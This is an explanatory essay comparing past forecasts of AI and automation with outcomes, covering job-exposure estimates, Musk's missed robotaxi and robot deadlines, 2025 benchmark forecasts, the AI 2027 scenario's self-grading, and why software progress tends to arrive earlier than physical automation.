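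This makes the 47% an estimate of exposure, meaning how much existing work machines might be able to do. Accountants got a score of 94%, which was the probability the model gave that a computer could do an accountant's job, not the share of accountants who would be out of work by some year. The estimate also depends heavily on the unit of analysis. In 2016 another group of economists looked at the tasks people do within each occupation and put only 9% of American jobs at high risk. Neither figure came with a deadline and an event that people can check, so neither can be judged right or wrong by what has happened by 2026.

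### Musk's dates for cars and robots

Elon Musk's forecasts are easier to grade because he usually names a year.

| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | October 2016 | End of 2017 | Tesla didn't make the trip |
| Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | April 2019 | 2020 | Tesla carried its first paying passengers in June 2025 |
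| AI "smarter than any single human" | March 2024 | 2025 | Mostly false |
| "Genuinely useful" humanoid robots working inside Tesla | July 2024 | 2025 | Not in significant use by January 2026 |

When the robotaxi service opened in Austin, it had 10 to 20 cars, each with a Tesla employee on board. It was more than four years late and tens of thousands of times smaller than Musk had promised. In January 2025 he told investors that Tesla planned to build about 10,000 Optimus robots that year, and that he expected to build at least several thousand. A year later he said Optimus was still in development and did no significant work in Tesla's factories.

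The forecast about AI is the hardest of the four to judge. *2025 in AI predictions* grades it "mostly false" and adds that AI's uneven abilities make evaluation difficult, since a model can beat most mathematicians and still fail at something a child can do.

Musk sells cars and robots, so his dates are partly advertising and partly targets for his engineers. His past dates are a good reason to distrust his next one, but they are weak evidence about the errors of forecasters who have nothing to sell.

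### Forecasts that came too late

Sceptics have also been wrong. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess. This was true at the time, but within two years a program had beaten him.

At the start of 2025, 421 people made numerical forecasts of AI progress for that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

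| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
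| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were unusually optimistic about how fast AI would improve. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Yet they underestimated progress on Cybench and OSWorld, and expected about half the revenue that the companies earned. One reason for the low revenue forecast is that the survey's revenue figure was months out of date. But even a forecaster who started from the correct $6.4 billion and tripled it would have been too low, at $19.2 billion.

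The forecasts overestimated scores on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and faulty tests may partly explain the error. An OpenAI audit in February 2026 found such tests in at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that solved every problem correctly could therefore have scored only about 84%, unless it had seen the expected answers in training.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel made a larger error. Its median forecast for the best 2026 score on a hard coding benchmark was 14%, but a model has since scored 33%. The two figures may refer to different sets of problems, so the true error could be smaller.

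Forecasts made decades ahead can also underestimate the pace of progress. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll of 21 people at a 2009 conference on general AI. The group gave a 50% chance that AI would pass a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030 and a Turing test by 2040. Language models were passing much harder exams by 2023. In a 2025 experiment, judges who chatted with GPT-4.5 and a person for five minutes picked the AI as the human 73% of the time. A longer test would be harder to pass, but 2040 now looks too late an estimate.

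One wrong input undermined Cotra's 2020 model of when computing power would be enough for transformative AI. She estimated spending and hardware prices well, according to a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of AI 2027. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, the actual rate gives a 243-fold gain instead of the 3.7-fold gain she assumed. She had relied mostly on a study of one fairly easy task, on which researchers had already found most of the simple improvements.

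### How AI 2027 has done so far

The scenario *AI 2027* contains many numerical predictions. Two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo, graded the ones for 2025 and concluded in February 2026 that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace they had described.

| Measure | Scenario | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
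| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% is an average of the scores for several categories. If the authors had counted each of their 15 predictions equally, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. They chose not to because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which they consider a less important sign of progress. This is a sensible reason, but the headline figure still depends on a choice they made after seeing the results. A mistake in their original graph matters as much, because the length of coding tasks that AI could do grew at 66% of the pace on the published graph but 104% of the pace their model implied.

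The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the most important prediction had gone badly. The scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and the authors gave themselves only 17% on that measure. Kokotajlo replied that the score was low mainly because they had overestimated the speedup at the start. Suppose they thought in April 2025 that AI was making research 30% faster and would soon make it 50% faster, but later decided that the speedup had been only 10% at the start and had since reached 33%. It would have grown by 23 points, more than the predicted 20. Measured from the original 30%, though, it would have grown by only 3 of the 20 points, for a score of 15%. The speedup may therefore be growing on schedule even though it is still smaller than predicted.

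In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% in its calculations. The increase isn't good evidence that progress had sped up, because the team had dropped some older predictions, including its inaccurate ones about mid-2025 benchmark scores. The team called its section on mid-2026 "more of a miss". In the scenario, China's government merged the country's AI projects, but this had not happened. The team's largest error was to expect AI to get more public attention than it did.

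All these scores come from the scenario's authors. Second Thoughts reinterpreted the scores but didn't regrade the predictions. The scenario also assumed faster progress than its authors' median forecasts. In a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027*, one of them placed it at roughly the "80th percentile" for speed, so a pace of 65% to 75% is not a serious miss.

A reader of Second Thoughts pointed out that AI 2027 contains two stories. In the first, existing trends continue until early 2027. In the second, AI suddenly takes over most office work. The grades so far cover only the first story, so they aren't strong support for the second. Lifland argues that evidence about the sudden change should appear before it happens, and METR's November report of faster research at Anthropic is the kind of evidence he means.

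Kokotajlo made an earlier forecast in 2021, describing what AI would be like in 2026. Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, claims in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo got nearly everything right. The exceptions were that AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than Kokotajlo expected, and that the wave of AI propaganda he predicted didn't arrive.

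### Early software and late robots

These cases suggest that AI passes software tests earlier than forecast and that machines take over physical work later. The 2016 AI Impacts survey allows a fairly direct comparison because the same researchers forecast both kinds of task. Their median forecasts were that a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, and that AI would match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition by about 2050. In February 2026, robots could fold T-shirts in the lab but still often failed with jeans. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had already reported that its model scored 118 out of 120 on a recent Putnam paper, above the best student's 90.

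But software hasn't always arrived earlier than forecast. The computer chess champion that Simon and Newell predicted required no robotics, yet it arrived thirty years late. The pattern fits the 1960s much less well than the last decade, when developers have had far more computing power and data.

In a 2004 book, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving in traffic as an example of something computers would find very hard. *Winning the Race With Ever-Smarter Machines*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, contrasts this with Google's 2010 announcement that its driverless cars were already on public roads. The demonstration came sooner than the economists expected, but sixteen years later most people still drive themselves. Physical Intelligence's robot likewise did ten of fifteen test tasks sooner than expected, but too slowly and unreliably for most employers.

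Adoption can be fast, as the AI companies' revenue shows. Customers can start using a better language model the day it comes out. The delays are longest when machines have to work reliably in the physical world and be built in large numbers, and full automation of production requires both.

### Which forecasts people remember

A list of famous failures gives a distorted picture of past opinion. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one large collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Some famous quotations may not be real. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but he denied saying it.

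More cautious forecasts attracted less attention. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article for Fortune, reported that researchers still had a "colossal job" ahead of them. In a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, while 42% correctly thought it would take more than 50. Simon's forecast of twenty years was a minority view by then. (Müller and Bostrom give slightly different percentages for the poll, but theirs add up to 62 and are probably numbers of people.)

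The long run of failed deadlines is little evidence of whether today's typical forecast is too early or too late. Machines still can't do all human work, so every forecast of full automation whose deadline has passed was too early. A forecast that is too late can't be counted as a failure until full automation arrives. If someone in 1965 had predicted it for 2150 and it comes in 2045, the forecast will have been wrong by more than a century, but nobody could know that today.

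Forecasts that give probabilities can be graded more fairly, but only when there are many of them. In the survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that by 2022 AI would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI could not do so by then, an outcome the median respondent had considered 90% likely. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

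### How much to adjust

How much to correct a forecast should depend on what it covers. The 2025 results suggest widening the range of forecasts for benchmark scores a year ahead, but give little reason to move them up or down. For the pace of AI research, AI 2027 is the best-documented case. Progress at 65% to 75% of the predicted speed takes a third to a half longer, so a forecast of four years would become five or six.

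Forecasts about physical products need a larger correction, especially when they come from the company selling the product. Musk predicted that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road within 20 months, but Tesla took 74 months to carry passengers in its first few. If a company promises a useful household robot in three years, ten years is a more realistic guess.

Forecasters shouldn't apply such corrections twice. In his 2025 forecast for a superhuman coder, Lifland had already moved the date from his model's December 2028 to 2030 to allow for things the model left out. In August he still thought this had been wise. By November he expected an even more capable system in 2027, so even a sensible correction may prove too large. Lee's median of 50 years for self-sufficient AI already assumes that robots will be slow to develop, so there is no reason to stretch it to 100.

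The past may also be a worse guide if AI speeds up its own development. I. J. Good predicted this in 1959, when he wrote that once a machine could design a better one, people would no longer need to work. His argument remains untested because nobody has built such a machine. Developers can now measure some acceleration, but the record of older forecasts provides no evidence about what will happen next.

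The acceleration so far has been in research, though, and the longest delays have been in physical work. Suppose full automation needs five more years of research at the old pace and then ten years of building and testing robots. If research goes 1.7 times as fast, as the AI Futures team estimated in November, it takes about three years and the total falls from 15 years to 13. If building and testing then take twice as long as planned, the total rises to 23. Full automation would come much sooner if AI could also shorten the building and testing.
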